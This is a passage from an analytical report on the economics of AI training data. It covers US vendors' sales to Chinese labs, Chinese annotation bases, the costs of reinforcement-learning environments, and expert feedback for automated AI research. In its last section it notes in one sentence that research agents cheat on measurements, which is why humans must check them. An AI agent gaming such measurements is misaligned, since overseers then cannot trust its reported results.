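American labs buy much of this work from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers as contractors. Some contractors earn hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025).

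Mercor was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day in spring 2026, or about $550 million a year (Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*). If all 140,000 annotators at the Chinese bases earned 4,000 yuan a month, their combined pay would be about $1 billion a year, less than twice what Mercor was paying.

AI labs spend billions of dollars a year on environments for reinforcement learning, according to Lawfare. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that a realistic copy of an office messaging app costs about $300,000. The labs train a model in an environment, see what it still can't do, and order more data for those tasks. In Lawfare's assessment, this has given a few American suppliers know-how that rivals would struggle to match. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that such companies have any lasting protection from competitors. If she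 is right, Chinese suppliers could catch up quickly.

For now, the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry sources cited in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. That figure covers all kinds of training data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

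Only part of this spending can be traced to particular companies. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) relays that Chinese labs account for at least $50 million of AfterQuery's annual revenue and about 2% of Mercor's, or $40 million given Mercor's annualized revenue of $2 billion. Surge, Turing and smaller companies would have to account for the other $400 million or so.

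Much of what these vendors sell is ready-made data that several customers can buy, so a Chinese lab may train on the same examples as an American one. Mercor's competitors have criticised its sales to China, and its chief executive denies helping Chinese customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). The US government hasn't seriously restricted these sales. If it did, China's own experts would become much more important to Chinese labs.

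### Does the bases' work reach China's best labs?

The evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that little does. Nathan Lambert found that Chinese labs often build their own training tasks instead of buying them. The blogger tomwong001 writes in *The data industry is still immature* that ByteDance and Alibaba have internal annotation teams to help with this.

Large technology companies keep sensitive labelling projects in centres they control rather than send them to outside suppliers, because the data can reveal what they are developing. Sixth Tone reports that company-owned centres are 97% to 98% accurate, which is better than most outside suppliers.

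The known work of independent annotators also has little to do with leading language models. In Guizhou they label scenes used to train cars to avoid obstacles and park. Feng (2025) visited a private labelling office in north-eastern China whose founder said demand had risen after DeepSeek's success, but its roughly 60 employees were labelling street maps. The new pilots focus on manufacturing, healthcare, transport and robots.

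Labs rarely name their data suppliers, so some work from the bases could reach them through contractors. The government's plan for experts to write reasoning data could also link the bases and the labs more closely. But labs probably wouldn't spend $500 million a year on American data if Chinese suppliers already offered something as good.

### Could annotation become a lasting advantage?

The best argument for the workforce is that it could collect data that nobody has collected yet. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets that Beijing organisations want, begins with world models and robots. The organisations want first-person videos of hands using objects, force readings from robot grippers and, in one case, labels that are 99% accurate. Collecting this data takes people, robots and access to workplaces. China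 has plenty of all three, and export controls on chips barely affect the work.

Cheap experts would also save Chinese labs money. In the earlier example of 10,000 reinforcement-learning tasks, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the tasks would cost $150,000 to $740,000 at the rates on the Alibaba and ByteDance platforms. Generating the attempts with a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token would take about 18,000 H20-hours, by the earlier estimate of an H20's speed, and would cost only $37,000 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. With a model that uses 800 billion parameters per token, the attempts would cost about 15 times as much, or over $550,000, so chips would again be a major expense for the largest models. The cost rises by less than the 20-fold increase in parameters because the estimate keeps each agent's cache the same size.

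American labs pay far more for people, but they can afford to, and they can also hire abroad. An American company could hire someone in Manila to do the same work as a woman in Jiangsu who tidies bookshelves with sensors on her hands. China's policy even encourages its labelling companies to take foreign orders.

Data can also leave the country that produced it. The Chinese robotics companies AgiBot and Fourier have released open training datasets, as Luong notes, and American researchers can use them. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from the American company Mercor. The data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day.

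Factory data is harder to obtain abroad because a competitor would need access to the machines, so it is probably China's most durable advantage in annotation. Simple image labelling is the least durable, because once a model drafts nine in ten labels correctly, people do little more than check them.

### Feedback on AI research

An automated researcher can learn a lot without annotators, because a computer can measure whether a change made training faster or a model more accurate. But each measurement requires an experiment, and more annotators wouldn't reduce the chip time the experiments take. If one attempt at a research task takes three and a half days on an H100, as the small training run described earlier did, 64 attempts take 224 days on one chip.

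Agents find ways to cheat, so people still have to check that the measurements are fair. They also have to judge which experiments are worth running. Few of the 140,000 people at the annotation bases could do either. The best judges are experienced AI researchers, whose time is already scarce, especially at a lab like DeepSeek, which reportedly also needs them for ordinary labelling.

Companies that use many research agents could get this feedback as a by-product. Whenever an engineer rejects an agent's proposal or corrects its code, the company gains an example of expert judgement on a real research problem. Anthropic uses many agents, so it has many opportunities to collect such examples. Chinese labs can do the same on a smaller scale. Their engineers' corrections would probably be more useful for training automated researchers than anything the annotation bases produce.
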